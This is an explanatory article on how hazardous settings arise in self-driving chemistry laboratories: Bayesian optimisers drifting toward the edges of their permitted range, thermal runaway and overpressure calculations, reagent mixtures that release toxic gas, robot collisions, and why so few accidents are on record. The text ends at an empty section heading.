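# Safety in self-driving laboratories: hazardous experiment settings and the constraints that block them

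## How a self-driving laboratory chooses and runs an experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones, and automated equipment carries it out. Chemists use these laboratories to find reaction conditions that give more product, and materials scientists use them to find recipes for thin films, catalysts, batteries and alloys. The software controls pumps, heaters, lamps and gas valves, and some of the settings it can choose would burst a vessel, start a fire, release toxic gas or damage an instrument. In a fully automatic run, no person reviews the settings before the equipment acts on them.

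Ross King, who has built laboratory robots since the early 2000s, warns that such machines could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions" (King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). The subject here is accidental harm from experiments that met the software's selection criteria. Deliberately using automated equipment to make a poison or an explosive is a different problem with different remedies.

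### From a table of runs to a closed loop

Robots alone do not make a laboratory self-driving. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, separate self-driving laboratories from high-throughput experimentation, where machines may run reactions very quickly but people have usually designed the experiments or fixed them at the start. In a self-driving laboratory the system itself selects each successive experiment. King draws the line in the same place: automation becomes self-driving only when the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed feedback loop. (He traces that architecture to Eve, a drug-screening robot from 2015. He helped to build Eve, so the family tree is an insider's, but the definition is common ground.)

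The older way of planning is the statistical design of experiments. *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a design as a detailed plan made before the experiment starts. In the simplest kind, the experimenter picks a low and a high value for each variable and lists every combination in a table. If the variables are temperature and flow rate, the table has four rows: both low, both high, and the two mixed cases. The experimenter then runs every combination, analyzes the results, and may draw up another table.

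The whole table exists before the first run, so a person can review it in advance. The NIST handbook advises checking that all planned runs are feasible, looking for impossible combinations such as very low pressure with very high gas flow, and being "bold, but not foolish" in choosing the extremes. The handbook offers this as advice on getting usable data, not as a safety rule, but a chemist who checks sixteen rows for impractical settings will probably also notice a row that would boil the solvent.

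Like a closed loop, classical experimental design can use feedback, but with a person involved between rounds. NIST warns against relying on one big experiment and recommends a series of small ones, each informing the next. *A Comparative Analysis of Sequential Active Learning Approaches* (Batista and Reis, 2026) compared a staged design of experiments with Bayesian optimisation, the method behind most self-driving laboratories, on a simulated experiment with several types of variable and on a simple two-variable benchmark. The staged design did consistently better in both. Two computational cases are limited evidence, and Batista and Reis do not declare a general winner. But the results suggest that a closed loop is optional, and that a laboratory can keep a readable table of planned runs when a few rounds would be enough.

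In a closed loop, that table doesn't exist in advance, because the software chooses row 17 only after the result of row 16 is in. Beforehand, a person can examine only the set of rows the software may choose from and the rule it uses to choose. With eight variables, that set contains too many combinations for anyone to read through.

### One turn of the loop on RoboChem-Flex

Timothy Noël's group in Amsterdam developed RoboChem-Flex, a platform for organic synthesis. The University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026) puts its cost at about $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for the group's previous system. Neither figure includes analytical instruments. The group has published the code and design files so that other laboratories can build their own.

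*A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes six campaigns run on the platform. In the first, the task was to use light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom carrying three fluorines) to a small ring-shaped molecule. The platform runs this reaction in slugs, short plugs of liquid that travel one after another through thin tubing past a lamp.

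On a web page, the user first names the reagents and specifies the space to explore. Here the space had eight variables: the concentration, the amounts of three other ingredients, the residence time (how long a slug stays in the reactor), the light intensity, the photocatalyst, and the oxidant. Residence time could range from 2 to 30 minutes, and there were five photocatalysts and two oxidants to choose from. The user also sets the goal, in this case high yield and short residence time, weighted nine to one. The software needs initial data, so before the loop began, the platform ran 15 experiments that a standard sampling method had spread across the ranges.

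At the start of each turn, RoBrains, the platform's optimisation program, proposes one value for each of the eight variables. A second program, OmniPlatypus, translates these values into device commands, building the experiment from small actions such as filling a syringe or drawing a reagent from a vial. Pumps have no setting for residence time, the time liquid spends in the reactor, so the software has to convert it into a flow rate using the reactor's volume. To keep liquid in a 3.95 ml reactor for 2 minutes, for example, the pump must run at 1.98 ml per minute. If someone swapped in a smaller reactor without updating the software, the pump would still run at that rate and the liquid would have less than 2 minutes to react.

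A small robot then draws the reagents from sealed vials and mixes them, and syringe pumps push the slug of liquid through the reactor. A nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer at the far end measures how much product has formed. It identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. RoBrains adds the result to the earlier ones, refits its statistical model, and proposes the next experiment.

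The platform ran this loop 35 times. After 13 runs it had found conditions that gave a 71% yield in 2 minutes. It deliberately explored other conditions in the remaining runs but found nothing better. When the chemists repeated the best conditions on a larger scale, they isolated the product in 70% yield.

In the best conditions found, the residence time of 2 minutes was the shortest the user had allowed, and the amount of one reagent, 3.5 equivalents, was the largest. In another campaign, Pilon and colleagues note that the best point lay on the upper limit of the space, and that a stronger lamp or a longer reaction might do better still. An optimiser will go to the edge of its permitted space whenever the results improve in that direction. The limits a user enters, perhaps without much thought, can therefore become the conditions the machine runs, and a good result at the edge tempts the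 user to widen those limits.

The platform also has what its makers call a human-in-the-loop mode, in which the robot collects samples for analysis on a shared instrument elsewhere and the measurements then go back to the optimiser. This mode exists mostly because inline instruments are expensive. "Human-in-the-loop" refers here to the analysis, not to anyone approving the next settings. With inline instruments, the loop can run 24 hours a day, according to the University of Amsterdam.

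### Why the planner tries settings with little data behind them

The planner proposes experiments. In some recent laboratories it is a language model that writes out procedures, but in most, including RoboChem-Flex, it is a Bayesian optimisation program. Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each experiment is expensive and the equation linking settings to results is unknown. It uses a statistical model to predict the outcome of every untried setting and a score to rank those settings.

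The usual model is a Gaussian process. Suppose the only variable is temperature and the outcome is yield. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to all the curves that could link the two. It treats the outcomes at any finite set of settings as jointly normally distributed. Two functions define it. The mean function gives the expected outcome at each setting before any data are collected, and the kernel gives the correlation between the outcomes at any two settings. The usual kernels encode the assumption, common among chemists, that similar settings give similar results. A length scale within the kernel sets how close two settings must be to count as similar.

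Each new result then narrows the range of plausible curves. The remaining curves lie close together near the measured points and spread apart where there are none (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*). At any untried setting *x*, the model therefore gives a mean μ(*x*), which is the expected outcome, and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which measures how much the plausible curves still differ.

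The score is the acquisition function. Several are in use, and Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions*, find that none is best for every problem. The easiest to follow is the upper confidence bound, which RoboChem-Flex used in the campaign above:

UCB(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

The planner runs the setting with the highest score. The multiplier κ controls how much uncertainty raises a setting's score. Some laboratories fix κ, but Pilon and colleagues let the software adjust the corresponding parameter as it went, raising it whenever three runs in a row gave similar yields so that the search would move on to less familiar conditions.

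In a hypothetical example, the laboratory is considering whether to run its next reaction at 80, 100 or 140 °C. It has already run many reactions near 80 °C, a few near 100 °C and none near 140 °C.

| Candidate | Predicted yield μ (%) | Standard deviation σ | Score with κ = 0.5 | Score with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 70 | 2 | 71 | 74 |
| 100 °C | 66 | 6 | 69 | 78 |
| 140 °C | 52 | 15 | 59.5 | 82 |

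With κ at 0.5, the planner stays at 80 °C. With κ at 2, it chooses 140 °C, although the predicted yield there is 18 points lower. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because the yield at 80 °C is well established and unlikely to be much above 74%, while the model's uncertainty at 140 °C leaves room for a yield of 82%. If the yield turns out to be low, the laboratory has lost one experiment, the standard deviation around 140 °C shrinks, and the search returns to lower temperatures. Desimpel and colleagues call this being "optimistic in the face of uncertainty", and without some of it a search tends to settle on the first decent result.

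The score is based only on yield, not danger. A standard deviation of 15 means that the predicted yield at 140 °C is uncertain, and plenty of settings with uncertain yields are harmless, such as an untried photocatalyst at room temperature. But uncertainty about yield and uncertainty about hazards tend to occur together. The yield at 140 °C is uncertain because nobody has run the reaction near that temperature, and for the same reason nobody has seen whether the seals hold or the mixture decomposes. The uncertainty term therefore favours conditions for which the laboratory has the least evidence of any kind. A chemist curious about 140 °C would probably look up the solvent's boiling point first, but the calculation includes no such check unless someone adds it.

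Lowering κ does not reliably solve the problem either. It keeps the search near 80 °C in this example only because the predicted yield falls as the temperature rises. If the predicted yield rose with temperature, even a planner with κ at zero, which considers only the prediction, would choose hotter settings, and many reactions do run faster at higher temperatures.

### Hazard, risk, constraint and interlock

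A hazard is something that can cause harm. A sealed tube of solvent heated above its boiling point is a hazard even if nothing goes wrong. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so it depends on the amount in the tube, the shield in front of it and who is nearby. RoboChem-Flex typically runs only 5 to 50 micromoles of material at a time. Pilon and colleagues then repeated their best conditions with larger amounts, in one campaign 200 times larger. Scaling up a reaction in this way keeps the kinds of hazard the same but can greatly change the risk.

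A constraint is a rule on settings or on outcomes. In a campaign on palladium-catalysed couplings, the Amsterdam group limited the temperature to between 110 and 150 °C. This is a constraint on a setting, so software can check it before anything runs. "The pressure must stay below 10 bar" is a constraint on an outcome, and checking it requires a measurement or a prediction. Not all constraints are there for safety. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, tell scientists to define constraints at the start, along with the variables and the goal, and give safety regulations, available resources and biophysical feasibility as examples. An upper limit of 150 °C might reflect any of the three, and anyone who later considers raising it to 170 °C needs to know which.

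An interlock is a device that stops or blocks equipment when a measured value crosses a limit, regardless of the planner's instructions, such as a pressure switch that cuts power to a heater. Constraints on proposals apply before the run, but an interlock acts during it and can still help if a constraint was wrong. A parts list does not always show whether a sensor serves as an interlock. For example, the syringe pumps of RoboChem-Flex have sensors that detect the end of the plunger's travel. Such a sensor is an interlock if it cuts the motor directly, but it only provides a measurement if the response is left to the control program.

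A laboratory has to distinguish three kinds of harm: harm to people, such as burns or toxic exposure; harm to equipment, such as a cracked reactor; and harm to the experiment itself, such as a spoiled sample. Wakabayashi and Otsuka put peeling films, short-circuited devices, failed analyses and "unsafe operation" in a single row of their table of practical difficulties, which makes sense for an optimiser because each can leave it without a usable result. But a laboratory can tolerate some of these failures far more often than others. A group might accept one run in twenty clogging, but not one in twenty injuring somebody, so a method that keeps failures down to 5% may be perfectly good for limiting clogs but useless for protecting people.

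The cases overlap, though. During the enzyme campaign on RoboChem-Flex, protein came out of solution and partly clogged the tubing, which harmed the experiment. An unnoticed clog can also distort a measurement, which then enters the model as a genuine result and affects later proposals. If the pump keeps pushing against the clog, the pressure rises.

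## How a proposed setting can cause physical harm

Besides making a pump push against a clogged tube, an ordinary instruction can cause a reaction to heat itself out of control, a sealed vessel to burst, a mixture to give off poisonous gas, old material to decompose in its container, or moving machinery to hit something. Most of what chemists know about these mechanisms comes from factories and conventional laboratories, where people chose the settings. The lessons also apply to self-driving laboratories because the chemistry does not depend on who or what chooses the settings, though factory accidents involve far more material than a self-driving laboratory normally handles.

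### Thermal runaway

Most of the reactions that industry uses release heat, according to *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a manual from ESCIS, the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission on safety. The heat does no harm as long as it leaves the vessel as fast as the reaction produces it. But the two rates depend on temperature in different ways:

heat produced at temperature *T* = *q*₀ × exp[−(*E*/*R*)(1/*T* − 1/*T*₀)]

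heat removed at temperature *T* = *UA*(*T* − *T*coolant)

Here *q*₀ is the rate of heat production at a reference temperature *T*₀, *E* is the activation energy of the reaction, and *R* is the gas constant. *U* measures how easily heat passes through the vessel wall, and *A* is the area of the wall. As the temperature rises, heat removal increases linearly, while heat production increases exponentially. As a rule of thumb, ESCIS estimates that a reaction runs two to three times faster for every 10 kelvin (10 °C) rise in temperature.

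Suppose a mixture at 80 °C sits in a bath at 70 °C, losing heat as fast as the reaction produces it, and some disturbance heats the mixture to 110 °C. It is now 40 degrees hotter than the bath instead of 10, so it loses heat four times as fast. But the reaction produces heat 8 to 27 times as fast, provided the reactants have not run out. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction again, in a process called thermal runaway. It often starts slowly enough for someone to intervene, but near the end a strongly heat-releasing reaction can give up almost all its energy in an instant.

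Temperature and concentration are the parameters that matter most, and a planner routinely varies both. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a review of 90 runaway accidents, lists them first among typical upsets. In one of those accidents, an operator apparently filled a resin reactor with a mixture containing about 75% of the reactive ingredient, dicyclopentadiene, instead of 50%. The reactor burst, and the accident killed three people and injured 11. The staff seem not to have known how sensitive the reaction was to that proportion.

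To judge a proposed setting, a chemist needs to know how hot the mixture could get if the cooling failed. The first step is the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm up if all the heat of the reaction stayed inside it:

Δ*T*ad = (heat of reaction × concentration) / volumetric heat capacity

The heat of reaction is in kilojoules per mole of the reactant that runs out first, and the concentration is in moles of that reactant per litre. The volumetric heat capacity is the energy needed to warm one litre of the mixture by one kelvin. Adding the temperature rise to the starting temperature gives the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR). This assumes that the cooling fails before anything has reacted. If half the reactant has already been consumed, the temperature rises only half as much.

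The MTSR covers only the reaction the chemist intended. At high temperatures the solvent, reactants or product may also start to decompose, which can release much more energy. ESCIS gives the example of a typical reaction, which releases 100 kJ per kilogram and heats the mixture by about 50 K, and an undiluted dinitroaromatic compound, which releases 2,000 kJ per kilogram when it decomposes, enough to heat it by about 1,000 K. So the third number is the temperature at which decomposition becomes dangerous. A common choice is the temperature at which decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate if no heat escaped. Bradley Silva, an engineer at the safety consultancy DEKRA, calls this temperature Td24 in *Avoiding Over-Pressurization in Synthesis Reactions*.

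A hypothetical reaction in a sealed vial releases 200 kJ/mol. The mixture has a heat capacity of 1.8 kJ per litre per kelvin, and decomposition becomes dangerous at 140 °C and above. The heat of reaction is between ESCIS's typical figures for a nitration (130 kJ/mol) and for the hydrogenation of a nitroaromatic compound (560 kJ/mol), and the heat capacity is reasonable for an organic solvent. If no heat escapes, each mole per litre of reactant raises the temperature by 200/1.8, or about 111 K.

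| Starting temperature | Concentration | Adiabatic rise | Peak if cooling fails | Distance from 140 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.3 mol/L | 33 K | 58 °C | 82 degrees below |
| 80 °C | 0.3 mol/L | 33 K | 113 °C | 27 degrees below |
| 25 °C | 0.8 mol/L | 89 K | 114 °C | 26 degrees below |
| 80 °C | 0.8 mol/L | 89 K | 169 °C | 29 degrees above |

A starting temperature of 80 °C is safe in the second row and a concentration of 0.8 mol/L is safe in the third, but the last row combines them and takes the mixture well into the range where it decomposes. Limiting the planner to 25–80 °C and 0.3–0.8 mol/L would still permit this combination, even though each of those four values appears in a safe experiment. Separate limits on temperature and concentration cannot exclude it without also excluding safe experiments, so a later section turns this calculation into a rule on the two variables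 together.

This calculation is a worst case and may be very pessimistic for a small vial. *Why Reactions Run Away*, by J. C. Etchells of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, gives the heat loss of ordinary laboratory glassware as 3 to 6 watts per kilogram per kelvin, against about 0.5 for a 2.5 m³ reactor. A few millilitres at 80 °C and 0.8 mol/L might therefore never get near 169 °C. But because large vessels lose heat more slowly per kilogram, small-scale experience is a poor guide to larger batches. Etchells describes reactions that seemed barely warm in laboratory glassware, or even needed heating, but heated themselves substantially in a plant. Fifty uneventful runs on a miniature platform are thus weak evidence that a chemist can safely repeat the best one with 200 times as much material.

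The 140 °C threshold also depends on how it is measured. In another of Etchells's cases, published laboratory tests put the start of decomposition at 270–299 °C, but after an explosion, investigators found that the material would decompose at 153 °C at plant scale. Andriani, Pio and colleagues, in *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems*, explain why such figures vary. A substance decomposes at every temperature, though more slowly when it is cooler, and the "onset temperature" is where the heating becomes detectable. It therefore depends on the vessel, the cooling and the instrument's sensitivity as well as on the substance.

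The risk also depends on how long the mixture stays hot. Sathanapally (2024), in *Thermal Hazards Evaluation for Flow Processes*, describes a reaction that a drug company's chemist wanted to run at 180 °C, although thermal tests had led to a recommended maximum of 140 °C. At 180 °C, decomposition would take an estimated four hours to reach its maximum rate. In a flow reactor, the mixture would spend only 7 to 10 minutes at that temperature, so the company ran the reaction on a small scale, with a chemist present and equipment that shut itself off if the tubing clogged. This safety margin depended on the liquid continuing to flow. A planner that changes the residence time also changes the margin, and a clog can eliminate it without any change in the setpoint.

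Lowering the temperature can also be dangerous. If a pump gradually adds a reagent to a mixture that is too cold, the reagent accumulates instead of reacting, and it can all react at once when the mixture warms up. The European Commission's list of upsets includes both low operating temperature and accumulated reactant.

### Overpressure in closed vessels

Silva argues that the main danger in a runaway reaction is pressure, and that heat by itself rarely injures people. Pressure rises in a closed vessel when the hot mixture's solvent boils, its ingredients decompose into gas, or a reaction that normally makes gas makes it too quickly. A planner can cause any of these by raising the temperature, and can also cause the last by increasing the amount of the gas-forming reagent.

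A vessel can also burst without any reaction. In a closed container, water exerts a pressure of about 1 bar at 100 °C, 5 bar at 150 °C and 15 bar at 200 °C. Berkeley Lab reports that someone overheated agar, a harmless jelly for growing microbes, in tightly capped bottles in a microwave oven. The bottles burst with enough force to blow the oven door off and throw pieces of glass 20 feet. Jefferson Lab (2014) circulated a notice about a 10 ml glass vial holding 3 ml of water and a nonhazardous material. The notice recommends estimating the highest pressure that heating could produce and comparing it with the rating of the container and its pressure release. The relevant parameters are temperature, heating time and how full the vessel is.

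Chemists can have good reasons to run a reaction above its solvent's boiling point. *High-Yielding Flow Synthesis of a Macrocyclic Molecular Hinge* describes a ring-forming reaction in chloroform, which boils at 61 °C. At 60 °C, only about 28% of the starting material reacted. In a pressurised flow reactor at 90–100 °C, between 85% and 93% reacted, and the yield more than tripled. An optimiser seeking a higher yield from this reaction would tend to propose temperatures at which chloroform stays liquid only under pressure. Whether those temperatures are safe depends on the reactor's tubing and fittings.

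The vial in the worked example therefore needs another limit besides the 140 °C for decomposition, which is the temperature at which the pressure exceeds what the vial can hold. With a volatile solvent, that limit might be below 113 °C, which would make the second and third rows dangerous as well. Silva's method for classifying reactions compares the MTSR with both limits. In his low-risk example, the MTSR is 100 °C, the vessel reaches its pressure limit at 120 °C, and decomposition becomes dangerous at 150 °C. In his highest-risk example, the MTSR is 150 °C and decomposition becomes dangerous at 100 °C, but the rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, opens only at 120 °C. Decomposition is under way by then, so the opening must be large enough for the gas from both reactions.

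### Incompatible mixtures and toxic gas

Some harmful settings involve no extreme values. Chemists often use a pair of reagents, DIC and Oxyma, to join amino acids into short chains called peptides. Erny, Lundqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing HCN in DIC/Oxyma-Mediated Amide Bond-Forming Reactions*, found that the pair always produced hydrogen cyanide, a highly poisonous gas, when used in the common solvent DMF with the growing chain attached to a solid support. This can happen at 20 °C, as Gui, Adjiman and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Most Kinetically Influential Reaction Pathway Driving the Generation of HCN*, so an upper limit on temperature would not prevent it.

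Here, a planner would change the solvent and the proportions of the reagents. Both affect how fast cyanide gas forms, according to the American Chemical Society's pharmaceutical roundtable (ACS GCIPR). A planner that scores experiments by peptide yield receives no information about cyanide unless someone has fitted a gas sensor. Safety and performance need not conflict. The roundtable reports that one greener solvent mixture, with the reagents in equal proportions, minimized cyanide formation and sped up the coupling.

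Changing one ingredient can also make a previously safe temperature limit too high. Sathanapally's reaction used the solvent DMSO, which can decompose explosively, and certain other substances make it do so at lower temperatures. The tests suggested that TBD, a strong base in the mixture, is one of these substances. A limit set for DMSO with a different base could therefore be too high with TBD. The company tried replacing DMSO with another solvent, DMI, but the decomposition behaviour was almost identical and the product was less pure. A planner that chooses from a list of solvents and bases may need a separate temperature limit for each combination.

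### Accumulation of unstable compounds

A slow reaction can be dangerous if it runs long enough and its heat cannot escape. HSE warns that stored reactive material can warm up gradually until it explodes, and that powder left in a drier can begin to decompose some time after the drier is switched off, because the insulation keeps it hot. Decomposition can also be autocatalytic, meaning its own products speed it up. Andriani and colleagues specifically recommend checking for this, since the material can seem stable for a while and then release its heat quickly.

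In 2012, acrylic acid stood for a long time in the warm upper part of a tank at a Japanese chemical plant. Its molecules joined in pairs and released heat, which set off a faster reaction that linked them into long chains. The tank had too few thermometers for anyone to notice the heat in time. According to the European Commission, the tank exploded while firefighters were trying to cool it, killing one of them and injuring 36 other people.

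A self-driving laboratory handles small amounts of material, but its stock solutions may stand at the machine for days, and its waste bottle collects the remains of every run. The resulting hazard depends on how long a campaign lasts, how long a mixture waits before analysis, and which reagents are used across runs. A planner might propose an oxidant on Monday and a fuel-like solvent on Thursday, and the two would mix in the waste bottle. Checking each proposal separately would not catch this, because no single proposal contains both.

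### Collisions of moving equipment

Robots add hazards that manual lab work does not have. *Chemist Eye* (2025), which describes a camera-based monitoring system for self-driving laboratories, lists collisions with people, spills caused by robots, and fires in the lithium batteries of mobile robots. *PREVENT* (2025) adds that the usual navigation and force sensors can miss small objects on the floor, such as a vial or a contaminated glove, and that a robot may drop a vial without detecting the drop. The vial may hold something toxic or flammable, so a minor handling error can become a chemical accident.

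In many laboratories the planner chooses only the experiment, and other software works out the movements. The risky parameters are then things like a rack position or the depth to which a needle descends. Where an optimiser does control motion directly, it can propose collisions as readily as it proposes bad yields. The robotics paper *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to choose the joint angles of a robot arm, and the arm frequently hit itself. One such collision was unlikely to break it, but hundreds could wear out the gearboxes, because each motor keeps pushing until it registers that it cannot move. The researchers planned 210 runs, so they tested every proposal in simulation first and gave any that collided a poor score without running it. (In a particle accelerator, the thing that collides is the beam, which a badly chosen magnet setting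 can steer into the wall.)

### Do optimisers drift towards danger?

Most of these mechanisms get worse at higher temperatures, at higher concentrations and over longer reaction times. Optimisers often move towards such settings, which is a common worry. They don't do so for every reaction, and when they do, it is usually because of the reaction and the goal.

Yield and speed often improve with harsher settings, so an optimiser may choose the harshest ones it is allowed. In the methyl acetate plant simulated in *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026), reactor temperature affected the yield more than any other variable, and the yield improved markedly above 451 K (178 °C). In a real experiment, Dunlap, Ethier and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous flow synthesis of pyridinium salts accelerated by multi-objective Bayesian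 optimization*, used an optimiser to maximise both the yield and the production rate of a salt at temperatures between 30 and 138 °C. They had set the upper limit because of the plastic tubing, which is safe up to 150 °C. The first reactions, at 85 °C, gave an average yield of 15%. Of the 30 reactions the optimiser then chose, 19 were at exactly 138 °C.

The optimiser never exceeded its limit. The chemists noticed points clustering at the 138 °C limit and decided to raise it. They replaced the plastic tube with a steel one and increased the temperature by hand before returning control to the optimiser. The yield rose from 90% to about 97% at 160 °C, but measurements at higher temperatures showed signs of decomposition, so they set the new limit at 168 °C. In the next 15 runs, the fastest production was again at the limit, although the highest yield was at 156 °C. The chemists widened the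 range carefully, but if someone had set the limit to 168 °C at the start, with the plastic tube still in place, the optimiser would probably have run experiments at that temperature too.

People also make hazardous changes to settings without software. Etchells mentions a catalytic reactor that ruptured after its inlet gas temperature was raised by 30 °C to improve performance. An optimiser differs mainly in making such changes many times a day.

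The uncertainty term can also lead a planner to extreme settings, regardless of the chemistry. A corner of the permitted range, where every variable is at its highest or lowest value, can have measured neighbours only on its inner side, so the model is usually less certain there than in the middle, and the acquisition function adds a larger bonus. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect on an artificial problem with three variables. The regions near the corners made up 2.5% of the space but received 60% of the first five proposals after the initial runs, while the interior made up 35% and received 2%. These figures are for strong exploration, with the multiplier κ from the first section set to 4. With κ set to 1, the effect was negligible.

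A corner setting can be mild or hazardous. The four rows of the table above are the corners of a range with two variables, and only one of them is both hot and concentrated. With eight variables there are 256 corners, most of which combine high values of some variables with low values of others. A planner that prefers corners tries extremes in every direction, including mild ones, and the results then determine where it stays. If the yield improves with heat and concentration, both the preference for corners and the results lead the planner to the hot, concentrated corner.

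Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017), weakened the corner preference by adding artificial data to the model that encode the assumption that the best setting is not at the edge. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues, in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026), recommend starting with a generous number of scattered experiments, or using Thompson sampling, in which the planner draws one plausible curve from the model at random and tries the best setting on that curve. These remedies aim to avoid wasted runs, and none of them forbids a setting. The scattered experiments can themselves be dangerous. In the worked example, about 14% of the permitted range gives a peak temperature above 140 °C, so a laboratory that began with 15 evenly spread runs, as RoboChem-Flex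 did, could expect about two of them to exceed 140 °C before the optimiser proposed anything.

In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) claim that the best settings usually lie at the limit of what is physically possible. They checked nine engineering design problems, including a pressure vessel, a welded beam and a planetary gear train. In all nine, the best design was on the boundary between designs that work and designs that fail. In their illustration, the lightest adequate aircraft wing would break if it were any lighter.

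The BE-CBO method exploits this. It trains a group of small neural networks on the successes and failures so far, and averages their outputs to estimate the probability that an untried design will work. An optimiser normally avoids designs that will probably fail, but BE-CBO allows them if the estimated probability of success is at least 0.5 − σ, where σ is the standard deviation among the networks' outputs. If σ is 0.2, for example, a design with an estimated 30% chance of working is acceptable. A failed design returns no performance figure, but it helps the networks locate the boundary between designs that work and designs that fail. With 200 evaluations per problem, BE-CBO matched or beat the competing methods on all but one of the nine design problems and three artificial ones. One competing method did slightly better on a beam with 30 variables.

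All of these evaluations took place on a computer, where a broken beam does no physical damage. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for the damage failures can cause, such as a motor burnt out by too high a voltage. Deliberately testing designs that will probably fail would be reckless in a real reactor where crossing the boundary into failure is dangerous.

The nine-out-of-nine result also may not fully extend to chemistry. The benchmarks come from mechanical design, where the goal is often to use as little material as possible without causing failure. That goal almost guarantees that the best design lies on the boundary. Tian and colleagues expect the same pattern in chemistry and materials science, but none of their nine problems is a chemical reaction. They also concede that the pattern does not hold everywhere, particularly when users set the limits themselves.

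A reaction's best conditions can lie well inside the range tested, because harsh settings also speed up the reactions that destroy the product or make something else. In *Accelerated Chemical Reaction Optimization Using Multi-Task Learning*, Taylor, Felton and colleagues (2023) optimised a palladium-catalysed reaction at temperatures from 50 to 150 °C. The best yield, 74.6%, came at 89 °C, because under harsher conditions the starting material turned into other products. Taylor and colleagues remarked on this because in many published campaigns the best conditions are the harshest available. Only the temperature was mild, though. The reaction time was 53 minutes out of a possible 60, and the amount of catalyst was 9% out of a possible 10%.

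A search method that uses no uncertainty bonus gave a similarly mixed result in *Across‐the‐World Automated Optimization and Continuous‐Flow Synthesis of Pharmaceutical Agents*. The software settled on 41 °C in a range of 30 to 70 °C, but it used the largest permitted excess of a Grignard reagent, a highly reactive organomagnesium compound. An optimiser can thus drift towards the limit of one variable but not another in the same reaction, and a chemist who knows which side reactions to expect can sometimes predict which variables will be affected.

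A falling yield gives some protection, because the planner then avoids settings that ruin the product. But the planner can detect the fall only after running reactions at those settings. Taylor's group began with 16 experiments spread across the whole range, before the software had any data showing that heat was harmful. A decomposition that bursts the reactor does its damage on the first run, before the planner has the data to avoid it.

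## Whether automation makes laboratories safer or more dangerous

Nobody knows how often self-driving laboratories burst reactors, start fires or injure people. The most direct published list of their accidents is in *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety software from Chinese universities and institutes. It includes reactions that overwhelmed the cooling under conditions an AI system had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups that brought incompatible reagents together, and biological experiments in which a departure from the protocol weakened containment. But it gives no laboratory, date or source for any of them, so a reader can't tell how many accidents there were or whether anyone was hurt.

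The same paper describes one failure in more detail. An AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unwanted ring-shaped molecule of the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. This harmed only the experiment, but the system ran those steps with a wrong record of what was in the flask, which could be dangerous with other reagents.

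Minor breakdowns are easier to find. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt the night's work at Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes and tests inorganic powders around the clock, until a graduate student fixes it from bed. At the Hein Lab in Vancouver, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues warn that one wrongly entered position could drive a robot arm into an expensive instrument. Examples of robot collisions with serious consequences come from outside laboratories. ExtremeTech's *Robot Collision Sets London Warehouse Ablaze, Delays Orders* (2021) reports that three robots crashed into each other in a grocery warehouse and caught fire. More than 800 employees had to leave the building, but nobody was hurt.

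### Why so few accidents are on record

Self-driving laboratories have no common scheme for reporting accidents or near misses (events that could have become accidents). Universities run their own schemes. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting*, for example, invites researchers to report equipment failures and unexpected reactions, but the university posts a report on its website only with the reporter's permission. The closest thing to a shared record in the United States may be the occurrence reporting system of the Department of Energy (2025), which owns the national laboratories at Berkeley and Oak Ridge. The department's review of reports from fiscal years 2018 to 2025 sorts them by environment, safety and health category. A fire in a self-driving laboratory would presumably be counted as a fire, and the category alone would not show whether software had chosen the temperature.

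Scientific papers don't fill the gap. In *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, Tobias and Wahab (2025) observe that safety has not been a focus of the field's literature, and that scientific publications in general seldom discuss it. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that studies report the error rate of each step, and how the system failed and recovered. Even a group that followed this advice would miss some errors, because robots don't detect all of them. *PREVENT* mentions robots reaching for a missing object, or gripping a rack in which a vial is out of place, without any sign that something is wrong.

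The lack of reported accidents is also weak statistical evidence of safety. Suppose a laboratory completes *n* runs without an accident, and the runs are independent and equally risky. The 95% upper limit on the chance of an accident per run is then about 3/*n*, because if the chance were higher, *n* accident-free runs would occur less than one time in 20. Tobias and Wahab cite a mobile robot that performed 688 experiments in eight days. If none of them had an accident, that would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 230. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free runs of similar chemistry. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI ran more than 36,000 reactions with an automated system, but these made proteins without living cells, so they provide little evidence about the safety of handling hot solvents under pressure.

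### What automation would have to improve on

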